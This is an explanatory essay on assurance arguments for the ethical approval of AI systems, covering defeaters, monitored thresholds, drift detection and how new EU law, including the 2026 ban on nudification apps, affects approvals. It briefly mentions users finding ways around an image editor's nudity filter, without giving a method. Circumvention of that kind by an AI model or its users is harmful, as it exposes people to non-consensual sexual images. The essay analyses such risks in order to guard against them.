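*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for how a doubt spreads through an argument. Each claim has one of three values: true, false, or unsupported, meaning the argument has not shown it to be either true or false. A claim that nobody has argued for yet is unsupported, but an assumption counts as true if the team has stated and justified it.

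In most reasoning steps, the parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its side claim are true. The side claim is a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. If any of these claims is not true, the parent claim is unsupported.

Defeaters have the same three values. An exact defeater states the negation of the claim it points to, while an ordinary defeater only calls a claim into question. The effect on the claim depends on which type it is:

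| Value of the defeater | Effect of an ordinary defeater | Effect of an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| False (the team has refuted it) | None; the claim keeps the value it would otherwise have | The claim is true |
| True (the team has sustained it) | The claim is unsupported | The claim is false |
| Unsupported (the team has not settled it) | The claim is unsupported | The claim is unsupported |

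In the last row, a claim loses its support as soon as someone attaches a doubt to it, and so does every claim above it, even if nobody has investigated the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a doubt bears on the claim. Without that judgment, one baseless letter could suspend a hospital's whole approval. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, instead treat a doubt's credibility as a matter of degree, so a team can record that a doubt is weak but can't quite be ruled out, which is often an accurate description of a single complaint.

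### Tracing a doubt through a small argument

Take the hypothetical AI assistant that urges a user in danger to seek help, gives them contacts, and tells no one else. The top claim is that following this rule is ethically acceptable. Suppose it rests on three subclaims:

- **Privacy:** Users can confide in the assistant without other people finding out.
- **Help:** Users whose lives may be in danger receive a usable route to help.
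- **Notice:** Users know in advance that the assistant will not alert anyone.

The side claim is that nobody affected could reasonably reject a rule with these three features. This bridging premise is the most contestable part of the argument, but writing it as a side claim at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

At first, the team has good support for all four claims, so the top claim is true. Then a journalist reports that some helplines do not answer at night. The team attaches an ordinary defeater to the help claim: "The helplines often fail to answer." Nobody has checked this yet, so the defeater is unsupported. The help claim becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim. The privacy and notice claims are still true.

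The team rings every helpline at all hours for two weeks. If nearly all the calls get through, the defeater is false, and the help claim and the top claim are true again. If a third of the calls fail, the defeater is true, and both claims stay unsupported, as they were before the test. The company then no longer needs to investigate, but it has to fix the helplines or revise the argument.

The proven doubt removes the team's reason for believing that users have a usable route to help, but it doesn't make that claim false. Although the calls failed, users might still be getting help from a text service that the assistant also recommends.

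To show that the help claim is false, the team would need to sustain an exact defeater: "Users whose lives may be in danger do not receive a usable route to help." It would do so by finding that the text service is also down and that none of the other contacts work.

Even then, the top claim is only unsupported. By the argument, the rule is acceptable if the side claim and the three subclaims are true, but nothing follows if one of them is false. Concluding that the rule is unacceptable would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. It would be like concluding that Harry is not in France because he is not in Paris, when he may be in Lyon.

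Likewise, the assistant's rule may be acceptable for a reason that the argument left out. Perhaps talking freely to the assistant helps people get through a crisis, and any other rule would make them too afraid to talk. This reason may well be wrong, but the fact that the helpline is broken doesn't disprove it.

### Lost support is not proof of wrongdoing

Most signals from outside a system therefore show that its approval has lost support, not that the system is unethical. A run of complaints usually challenges one subclaim or the evidence for it, while new regulatory guidance may challenge a side claim. In either case, the correct value for the top claim is "unsupported".

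To go further, a critic has to sustain an exact defeater against the top claim. Under the PRAISE definition, that defeater is the claim that somebody affected could reasonably reject the use. One such person is enough, but the critic still has to argue that the objection is reasonable, which takes more than a complaint log or a poll.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that how much an unsupported claim matters depends on the wording of the top claim. If the top claim is "the system is safe", the team has more work to do before it knows whether that is true. If it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an unsupported claim is as bad as a false one. A company that tells the public it has shown its assistant's rule to be ethical is making the second kind of claim, so it would have to withdraw that statement as soon as the argument lost its support, even if the rule later turned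 out to be fine.

### Should the argument begin with reasons or with doubts?

Supporters of eliminative argumentation want the case to be built around doubts. Their main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod safety case. According to the official review of the crash, everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and thought they were only documenting what they already knew. A company could easily reason the same way about an assistant that millions of people have used without complaint.

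Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, which gives reasons why the claim is true. They accept that negative arguments are a useful check on bias, but note that formal safety processes already include several layers of review and challenge. They also quote their colleague Natarajan Shankar, who thinks an assurance argument should be "a brief, not a debate". Their system allows either style, so a team that favours elimination can attach an exact defeater such as "the system is unsafe" near the top of the case and refute every reason for believing it.

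A list of doubts can be incomplete. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the reasons are sufficient with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. A positive argument has the same gap, usually in a side claim that the team has considered everything relevant.

The two camps also seem to disagree about what a team gains by removing a doubt. On the Baconian view, the team's confidence in the claim increases. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, refuting an ordinary defeater only restores the claim to its status before the doubt was raised. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, leave the question open. Diemert and Weber take a position in between by limiting how much confidence a claim without positive evidence can gain when doubts are removed.

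That limit makes sense for ethical claims. A company could refute every objection to a product that benefits nobody, and the PRAISE pattern would still require evidence that the affected groups benefit. The eliminative method does suit the question of whether anyone could reasonably reject the product, because that question is about objections. An ethics team would do best to argue positively for the benefits and use defeaters to test whether the people who bear the risks have a reasonable objection.

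Who works on an assurance argument may matter more than its format. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a trial, in which a defence lawyer's bias does little harm because a prosecutor has the opposite bias. They recommend that critics inside the company, and then critics outside it, look for flaws in the case. For an ethical case, the outside critics should include people who would bear the burdens.

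### Doubts that the team decides to live with

A team that can't refute a defeater has other options, such as changing the system or narrowing the claim. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold, whose makers could claim only that it works reliably above freezing. Similarly, a company whose helplines work in only one country could restrict its acceptability claim to users there, provided it stops offering the assistant elsewhere.

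The remaining option is to accept the doubt as a residual risk, which means that nobody has refuted it but the team considers it tolerable. Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification covering how likely the problem is and how bad it would be. The defeater then counts as false within the argument, and the top claim can be true again.

This is necessary in practice but easy to abuse, because the team can restore an approval by writing a paragraph, without changing the system. Barrett and colleagues also observe that Assurance 2.0 doesn't appear to include a method for carrying out the risk assessment. They found the assessment especially difficult for new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack, because nobody can estimate the likelihood or severity of an attack they can't yet describe.

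An ethical claim also has to account for who bears a risk, not just how likely and severe it is. Suppose there is a small chance that Dora misunderstands patients with strong accents and wrongly discharges them. A hospital might accept the overall risk as negligible, even though it falls entirely on those patients and not on the hospital. An ethical version of the method should therefore require the written justification to cover who bears the risk and whether they could reasonably object. This goes beyond Assurance 2.0, but it follows from the priority that PRAISE gives to justice.

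### Doubts that arise after deployment

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate their rules with an electrician who has installed a new light. The electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A critic objects that these parts may be in order now and fail next week. The electrician needs to revise the argument by stating how long the light should keep working and why. A critic could raise the same objection to an ethical approval that has no date or conditions.

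In Assurance 2.0, however, defeaters are supposed to be temporary. They are active while developers build the case or assessors explore it. By the time the case is finished, the team should have refuted each one or accepted it as a residual risk. The team can keep refuted defeaters as commentary for later readers, but they no longer affect the argument.

Settling a doubt once works well for a claim whose support will not change. It works less well for an approval that can lapse, because a team may refute a doubt today using facts that are no longer true next year. The team needs to be able to reopen the doubt, and it needs a threshold for deciding when to do so.

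Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has moved partly in this direction. Barrett and colleagues want the process to handle threats discovered after deployment and to give developers a quick way to investigate them. They also suggest a new category of residual doubt, "contextual doubt", for external factors that affect a system's safety but that the developer can't control. They describe this analysis as preliminary. It concerns safety, but new laws, court rulings and shifts in public opinion would fit the category well if someone extended it to ethics.

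### Which doubt should the team investigate first?

Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, a single unresolved defeater is enough to leave the top claim unsupported, so the team has to settle all of them eventually. The order still matters for a system that is already in use, since people may be coming to harm in the meantime. Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as those that challenge a reasoning step.
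2. Next, take those that would require the biggest changes to the system or the argument if they proved true, because such changes could make work on smaller doubts redundant.
3. Rank the rest by a score. Add the probability that the defeater is true to its impact, and divide the total by the effort needed to settle it. The team can give each of the three quantities a weight.

"Impact" here means how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Barrett and colleagues try the method on a claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One doubt is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the model online might not follow the shutdown procedure. Using made-up numbers and equal weights, the scores are:

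- Unnoticed attacks: (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38
- Ignored shutdown procedure: (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85

The developer should therefore investigate the unnoticed attacks first. The impact figures are so small that they barely affect the result. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. The method also assumes that the defeaters are independent, which they often won't be, because a company that ignores its shutdown procedure may well be neglecting its monitoring too.

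The impact figures depend on doubtful estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues calculate that even this small part of a safety case, with seven components, would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and they doubt that anyone could achieve that. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that the absolute values mean little, and use them only to compare the strengths of different arguments or different parts of the same one.

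A more serious flaw for an ethical claim is that the score favours doubts that take little effort to settle. Suppose one doubt is that the assistant's privacy notice contains a misprint, with a probability of 0.5, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1. Its score is 5.1. Another doubt is that users in crisis never use the contacts the assistant gives them, with the same probability, an impact of 0.3 and an effort of 0.9. Its score is 0.89. The second step might still give the more important doubt priority, if the team realised how much would have to change. It would be safer to add a rule that any doubt about serious harm to an identifiable group is handled first, however much effort it takes.

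## How is a signal turned into a defeater with a threshold?

Engineers of self-driving vehicles already use safety performance indicators to reopen doubts they once settled. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators. Each has a metric, a threshold, and one claim in the safety case that depends on whether the metric stays within the threshold. For example, the share of pedestrians that a camera misses becomes an indicator when engineers set a limit of one in a hundred and attach it to the claim that the car detects people in time to stop.

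Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out the reasoning behind the standard. If a reading crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The claim can also be false while every reading stays within its threshold, because a metric covers only some of the ways a claim can fail. For example, the camera might detect every pedestrian, but half a second too late.

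Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, warn of harm before it happens. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and an ethical version of the standard shouldn't either, because a company shouldn't wait for deaths among its assistant's users before it responds.

Indicators also differ in how often they change. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) distinguish three types. Runtime indicators produce a steady stream of readings. Event-driven indicators change only when something specific happens, such as a major software release. People reassess periodic indicators at long intervals. For an AI assistant, the share of crisis conversations in which it gives a helpline number would be a runtime indicator, a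 new statute would be event-driven, and an annual survey would be periodic.

### Starting from assumptions

It is easy to collect too many metrics. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, recalls that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 a month just before it lost the Columbia, and none helped to predict the loss. She proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions that made the design seem safe. Each indicator should come with the assumption it tests, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption no longer holds.

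In her example, NASA responded to that accident by setting up an independent authority to approve exceptions to its safety requirements. The reform relied on the assumption that engineers would go through the authority, but they might start to work around it if approvals took too long. A rise in approval times would therefore be a warning sign before anyone had skipped a review. Leveson limits her paper to safety but says that the ideas apply to other properties of a system.

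Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a fourth part, the exposure, or the period or number of occasions the measurement covers. "At most two failures" means little unless we know whether it is two in ten or two in a million. They also link each indicator to the claims and assumptions it bears on, so a reader can trace a bad reading to the part of the argument it affects.

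*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published precedent for a defeater with a threshold. Laxman and colleagues argue for the safety of a function that steers a car through roadworks. Experts rate the lowest-level claims, and where too much uncertainty remains, engineers raise defeaters and try to eliminate them. Resolving some doubts requires data from real roads, which nobody has before deployment. One such doubt is that the car's controller might hit the limit of its output. Laxman and colleagues turn this doubt into two indicators, one for the upper limit and one for the lower, each with a maximum permitted rate. They write these rates as symbols, without numerical values, and had not yet gathered field data.

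### Building a monitored defeater

A monitored defeater is a doubt that current readings refute but that becomes active again if the signal crosses its threshold. Using one for an ethical claim extends these safety methods and is not established practice.

Consider again the hypothetical AI assistant, and suppose that two weeks of test calls refuted the doubt about whether its helplines answer at night. That result will go out of date. To keep the doubt under watch, the team could take these steps:

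1. Name the part of the argument at risk. Here it is the subclaim that users whose lives may be in danger receive a usable route to help. For other doubts it may be a side claim.
2. Write the bridging premise: "A route to help is not usable if more than one call in ten goes unanswered." This is an ethical judgement, and people who might depend on the helplines should have a say in it.
3. Choose the signal. The team could make 20 test calls a week at random hours and count those that nobody answers within two minutes. The helplines' own statistics would be cheaper, but they may leave out callers who gave up.
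4. Set the threshold. For reasons explained below, the team decides on four unanswered calls in a week.
5. Refute the defeater with the present reading, from a large enough sample.
6. Date that reading, and say when it expires.
7. State what a crossing does to the argument, and who must respond.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives an invented example that helps with the fifth step. When a test finds no failures in 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends to a failure rate of 13.7%, so the result cannot support a claim that the rate is at most 10%. With no failures in 60 attempts, the upper limit falls to 6%, which supports the claim. By the same arithmetic, 25 calls, all answered, would not refute a doubt that more than one call in ten goes unanswered, but 60 would.

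*R-BED* also gives each piece of evidence a review-by date, an optional expiry date, and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner. For the helplines, such an event might be the end of a charity's funding. When the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported reverts to "Unresolved". After a smaller change, a person may only need to confirm that the evidence still holds, or the team may have to repeat the test before using the evidence for new decisions.

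An ethical argument should depart from UL 4600 at the last step. Under the standard, crossing the threshold falsifies the claim, which is too strong here. Four unanswered calls are a reason to doubt that users can get help, but they don't prove that users can't. Crossing the threshold should instead activate an ordinary defeater, which leaves the subclaim and the top claim unsupported until somebody has investigated.

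The team also has to write all this down so that its successors can use it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and identifies 16 things worth documenting about a doubt, including who raised it, how severe it is, how someone will monitor it, what would prompt a fresh evaluation, and what risk remains after any fix. The card is new, and Gohar and colleagues have so far tried it on two case studies.

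Some failures will involve signals that nobody chose to watch. Ratiu and colleagues suggest adding indicators that check the others by detecting any accident that occurred while all the lower-level readings were good. The company behind the assistant could do the same. If a user is seriously harmed after following the assistant's advice and no threshold was close to being crossed, the team has been watching the wrong things. A systematic search for warning signs also helps. Leveson describes a drinking-water plant where researchers identified 43, of which the staff were already using only six, and management added 14 to its safety system.

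### The air-quality condition in PRAISE

The PRAISE pattern already includes an ethical argument with a condition of this kind. In the robo-taxi example from Porter and colleagues, cleaner air is one benefit for people living along the routes, and the council would re-evaluate the service if air quality fell below an agreed threshold.

That gives a signal, a threshold and a response. It lacks a figure, a measurement period, a date for the first reading, and a bridging premise that explains why the threshold matters. The premise is important because air quality can change for reasons unrelated to the taxis. If smoke from a forest fire drifts over the city for a month, air quality falls below the threshold, but the taxis didn't cause this and residents may still be better off with them. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a factory closes, the air improves and the threshold is never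 crossed, even though the taxis have brought no benefit.

The council can determine what to measure only from the argument's written premise. If the premise is that the taxis make the air cleaner, the council should compare streets on the routes with similar streets elsewhere. If the premise is that residents have tolerable air, whatever the cause, the simple reading is the right one.

The agreed response is to re-evaluate the service, not to withdraw it. This fits Porter and colleagues' insistence that people should not automate the pattern or work through it "mechanically". Software can still help. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework that links each monitor's output to a particular claim, so that new readings can reinforce, weaken or reopen it. A council could use something similar to detect when the threshold is crossed,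 but people would still have to decide whether residents now had a reasonable objection.

### How much evidence should trigger a review?

A threshold that is too sensitive wastes people's time, and one that is too lax leaves them exposed to harm. Decision theory gives a simple way to balance the two.

Let *p* be the probability that the approval has lapsed. If the team reviews it and nothing is wrong, the review costs *C*f, the cost of a false alarm. If the team does nothing and the approval has lapsed, the cost is *C*m, the cost of a miss. Assume that the right decision adds no cost in either case. The expected cost of reviewing is then (1 − *p*) × *C*f, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *C*m. Reviewing is better when

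*p* × *C*m > (1 − *p*) × *C*f,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*f / (*C*f + *C*m).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the team should review the approval whenever the probability of a lapse exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

To find that probability, the team starts with its estimate from before the new evidence, say 2%. It then gets a reading that is ten times as likely if the approval has lapsed as if nothing has changed, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. The prior odds are 2 to 98, so the new odds are 20 to 98, a probability of 20/118, or about 17%. That exceeds the 10% threshold, so the team should review the approval, even though it is probably still sound.

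The same calculation gives a threshold for the signal itself. To raise a 2% probability to 10%, a reading needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5.4. Imagine that one test call in twenty goes unanswered when the helplines are working normally, and one in five when the service has broken down. With 20 calls a week, the results are:

| Unanswered calls out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lapse |
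|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 7% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% |
| 5 | 78 | 61% |
| 6 | 369 | 88% |

The team set the threshold at four unanswered calls because three leave the probability below 10% and four raise it well above that. Four unanswered calls in one week are a good reason to check whether the helplines have deteriorated, though they don't prove it.

### Why suspension needs a different threshold

A mistaken review takes some staff time. If the company suspends the assistant by mistake, users in danger lose something that was pointing them towards help. Suppose the people affected consider a mistaken suspension twice as bad as leaving a lapsed approval in force for another week. The rule then gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 1), so the company should suspend the assistant only when the probability of a lapse is above 67%. In the table, this threshold corresponds to six unanswered calls.

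At five calls, a lapse is more likely than not, but the team has too little evidence to suspend. Another 20 calls the same day would usually settle the matter without a week's wait. Starting a review early is worthwhile partly because it produces that evidence.

For other systems, a missed lapse may do more harm than a mistaken suspension. If an AI system decides who loses a welfare benefit, for example, a missed lapse may leave a family without food, while suspending the system by mistake does little harm if caseworkers can easily take over. The suspension threshold could then be very low. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the related point that the seriousness of the consequences should help determine how strong the evidence for a use must be. It calls for triggers for a new validation and for authority to suspend.

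There are also responses in between. Ratiu and colleagues list reducing a vehicle's speed, keeping it out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The company could replace a failing helpline, or restrict the assistant to countries where the helplines still answer.

The formula doesn't show that the two errors usually hurt different people. The company pays for a false alarm, while a miss mostly harms users and their families. If the company estimates both losses by itself, it has an incentive to understate the harm from a miss.

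### Catching slow drift

A service can also decline so gradually that no single week looks alarming. Denney and Pai call one version of this "practical drift", in which operators relax a safeguard to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they relax another.

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along the ground with a camera and a neural network. A backup is supposed to disengage the network when it goes wrong, and did so in 24 of 32 test trials, or 75%. They then imagine that the operators let the network run for longer before disengaging it, and that the backup fails, by the original standard, in four of the next ten operations. Pooling these results with the test results lowers the backup's estimated reliability to 30 out of 42, or 71%. Together with new data on how often the runway markings are obscured, this raises the estimated probability that the aircraft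 will run off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

The risk is now about 1.5 times the approved level but still in the same official category, "low", so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. When the operators relax a second safeguard, the estimated risk rises to 24 in 100,000, and the system no longer meets its safety target, even if there have been no accidents. Denney and Pai recommend tracking the ratio of current risk to approved risk and its trend.

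A cumulative-sum test does this for a stream of readings. Each week, the team takes its running total, adds the number of unanswered calls and subtracts two. If the result is negative, the team resets it to zero. Two is halfway between the one unanswered call a week that the team expects and the three that would represent a decline worth catching. While the helplines work normally, the total stays close to zero. If they decline a little, the small excesses add up. Suppose that the alarm sounds when the total reaches five:

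| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered calls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

No week reaches the review threshold of four, but the test sounds the alarm in week 8.

The main benefit of the cumulative-sum test is fewer false alarms. A weekly threshold of four would detect a decline to three unanswered calls a week in about three weeks on average. But it would also give a false alarm about every 14 months, so a company with 50 such monitors would get more than three a month. Raising the threshold to six reduces false alarms to about one in 60 years for each monitor, but detection then takes about 15 weeks. The cumulative-sum test has roughly the same false alarm rate as a threshold of six and takes about five weeks. These figures assume that the calls are independent, which they won't be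 if one power cut silences every helpline.

The test works only if the baseline stays as it was on the day of approval. A team that recalculates what is "normal" every year will absorb the decline into the baseline. Thresholds can drift too. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, Leveson recounts, somebody turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, and the alarm temperature was raised to match. The plant lost its early warning of the 1984 disaster as a result. Changing a threshold in an ethical argument should require as much scrutiny as the original approval. *R-BED* acknowledges a similar gap. Its rules apply to each change to a system separately, which means many small changes could pass unnoticed, and it advises organisations to limit the cumulative total.

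### Updating confidence with Subjective Logic

Some researchers want each reading to adjust the team's confidence in a claim, not just to trigger a response at a threshold. Herd and Heinemann do this with Subjective Logic, a system for reasoning about uncertain beliefs. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which add up to 1. Suppose there are *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against. Adding a constant *W* to them gives a total, *T* = *r* + *s* + *W*, and each part of the opinion is a share of it:

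*b* = *r*/*T*, *d* = *s*/*T*, *u* = *W*/*T*.

*W*, usually 2, controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. An opinion also has a base rate, usually 0.5, which is the probability someone would assign with no evidence.

Herd and Heinemann apply this to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not have been good enough.

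In a driving simulator, a monitor checks the software in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method merges each window's results with the existing opinion. If the window contains violations, the method also moves some belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the strength of the evidence that the indicator has failed.

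With one violation in ten frames, the window's disbelief is 1/12, or 0.083. The penalty therefore moves 8.3% of the belief to disbelief, and belief falls from 0.96 to about 0.88. If the method simply added the new counts to the old ones, belief would barely change, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. In the simulations, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly. In a short night-time segment, much of the uncertainty remained because there was too little evidence.

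The asymmetry suits ethical claims in one respect, because a month without complaints is only weak evidence that users are content, while one well-documented injustice can matter a great deal. Herd and Heinemann also suggest increasing the uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, so that an old approval gradually looks less secure. To avoid overreacting, a team could respond only after a drop in confidence has lasted for a minimum period.

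However, the result is deliberately not a Bayesian probability, so the team should not use it in the cost rule. The rule already accounts for the harm of a miss by lowering the threshold for action. The penalty accounts for the same harm by lowering the belief, so using both would count it twice.

### Can ethical claims bear these numbers?

It is doubtful because the 2% prior in the example is invented and no record exists of how often ethical approvals lapse. Even engineers with much better data make poor estimates. Leveson notes that Boeing assumed one battery failure of a certain kind in 10 million flight hours on its 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

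Ethical claims have a further problem, because the evidence may be clear while the bridging premise remains in dispute. The decision to review can then depend on the team's confidence in that premise, a number for which nobody could provide evidence. Suppose the 17% calculated earlier is only the probability that the helplines have deteriorated. If the team is 70% confident that such a deterioration would make the assistant's rule unacceptable, the probability of a lapse is 0.17 × 0.7, or 12%, and the team should review. If it is only 50% confident, the probability is 8.5%, and it should not.

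*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points to a similar difficulty in setting acceptable levels of risk. People often discuss AI ethics before any harm has occurred, so they have to infer how severe the harm would be.

The alternative is a yes-or-no trigger without probabilities, such as "four or more unanswered calls". When deciding what to monitor, Leveson would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, it deserves consideration. *R-BED* also avoids numerical weights. It assigns each risk to a monitoring tier using the first rule that fits from a short list, and reports which rule it used so that others can challenge the choice. That would be an advantage in an ethical dispute, because a patient representative can argue with "four calls" more easily than with a likelihood ratio.

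Yes-or-no triggers lose information, though. If the trigger is four unanswered calls, three look the same as none. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates the performance of machine-learning components in different situations, criticises runtime monitors for usually reporting only whether a system has violated a constraint, without any measure of confidence. Herd and Heinemann add that a yes-or-no indicator can refute a claim but cannot count a long run of good results in its favour.

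A yes-or-no trigger also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. On the assumptions in the earlier table, a team that reviews at four calls but not at three is treating a miss as somewhere between 3 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody calculated the ratio. In ethics, the cost rule is probably most useful in reverse, as a check on a threshold that people chose for other reasons. The affected groups can then say whether 3 or 14 seems right to them.

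The best approach for a frequent signal like the test calls is to use the arithmetic to choose a trigger, then publish it in plain words with the assumptions behind it. Statutes and court rulings are too rare and too varied for likelihood ratios or running totals to be much use, so for those the team needs a yes-or-no trigger and a person who reads the law.

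## When does new legislation or regulator guidance show that an approval has lapsed?

New legislation can make the use of an AI system unlawful, and anyone can check this against the text and its dates. A team may also learn from the legislation of a reason against the use, such as a harm that the assessors overlooked. That reason may have applied for years before the law did, and it may apply in countries the law does not cover. A team therefore needs to track the law and the reasons behind it separately.

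Safety engineers already treat new law as grounds for revising a safety argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a life cycle for the safety arguments of automated vehicles. It lists new laws, standards and best practices among the triggers for a revision, although it regards data from the road as the main source of improvements. It distinguishes recalibrating an assumption from changing the structure of the argument. If legislators postpone a deadline, a team may only have to change a date, but a ban may require a whole new branch of the argument. Applying this to ethical claims extends the paper's work.

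### From proposal to repeal

An EU regulation starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt it. It enters into force shortly after publication, but each duty is binding only from the date on which that duty starts to apply. Legislators may later amend or repeal the regulation.

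The dates on which a law enters into force, applies and becomes enforceable can be far apart. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its list of prohibited practices applied from 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing that list did not apply until August 2026. A claim that a prohibited system was lawful in the EU therefore became false in February 2025, a year and a half before enforcement could begin.

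The table proposes a response to each stage. It assumes that the acceptability claim rests partly on a subclaim, "lawful here".

| Stage | "Lawful here" | Acceptability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Still true; log the proposal outside the argument | Attach a defeater only if the proposal reveals a credible objection that the argument missed |
| Adoption | Still true; open a review | Examine the legislators' reasons and attach any new doubt |
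| Entry into force | Confirm the dates and exemptions | No change |
| Application | False, if the system does what the law forbids | Unsupported, because a subclaim is false |
| Amendment | Check again | Check any part of the argument that relied on the old rule |
| Repeal | May become true again | Earlier doubts remain until someone refutes them |

Proposed rules should not be added to the argument as defeaters, because under Assurance 2.0 an unsettled defeater leaves a claim unsupported. If every bill counted as a defeater, few approvals would remain valid through a busy parliamentary session. It is better to open a review when the rules are adopted, since the text is then final and the duties usually start later. Loba and colleagues insist that a deployed system should never have an invalid argument, so the team should finish its revision before the date of application.

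On that date, the team can sustain an exact defeater, "This use is not lawful here", against the subclaim that the use is lawful. Losing that subclaim leaves the acceptability claim unsupported but doesn't make it false, so a statute alone never proves that a use is unethical.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

A nudification app uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. The AI Act's original list of prohibited practices did not mention such apps, and evidence of harm accumulated after negotiators finished the text. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from media coverage. It analyzed about 30% of them more closely and flagged systems that make nude or sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, including children.

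The Act already prohibited AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in seriously harmful ways. The Commission concluded that neither prohibition covered nudification, because the apps do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The victim may never have used the app or known it existed.

Regulators were slow to see a need for change. When the Commission consulted national governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no reason to amend the list, mainly because they had little experience of applying it. In a public consultation that summer, just over 10% of the 547 respondents proposed additional prohibitions, and several raised the problem of nude images. By March 2026, the Commission had told a lawmaker that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*.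 Lawmakers and governments were by then pushing to add a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments already under negotiation.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament voted for its amendments on 26 March and adopted the final text on 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

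The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material, or if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

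On the day the EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these apps. The Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for larger companies, but Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it is the lower figure for small and medium-sized firms.

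The ban affects approvals differently depending on the product. If an app exists to undress people in pictures without their consent, the claim that it was ethically acceptable never had adequate support. The European Union describes such pictures as sexual violence that violates dignity, autonomy and private life, and a woman shown in one of them could have made the same objection in 2023. The ban made the app unlawful on 2 December 2026 but did not change its ethical standing.

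A general image editor is a harder case. Suppose its developer approved it in 2024 because a filter blocked obvious requests for nude pictures, but users later found simple ways around the filter. The approval may have lapsed when those methods spread, well before the ban. The developer now needs a new subclaim that its safeguards reliably prevent sexual images of people who have not consented.

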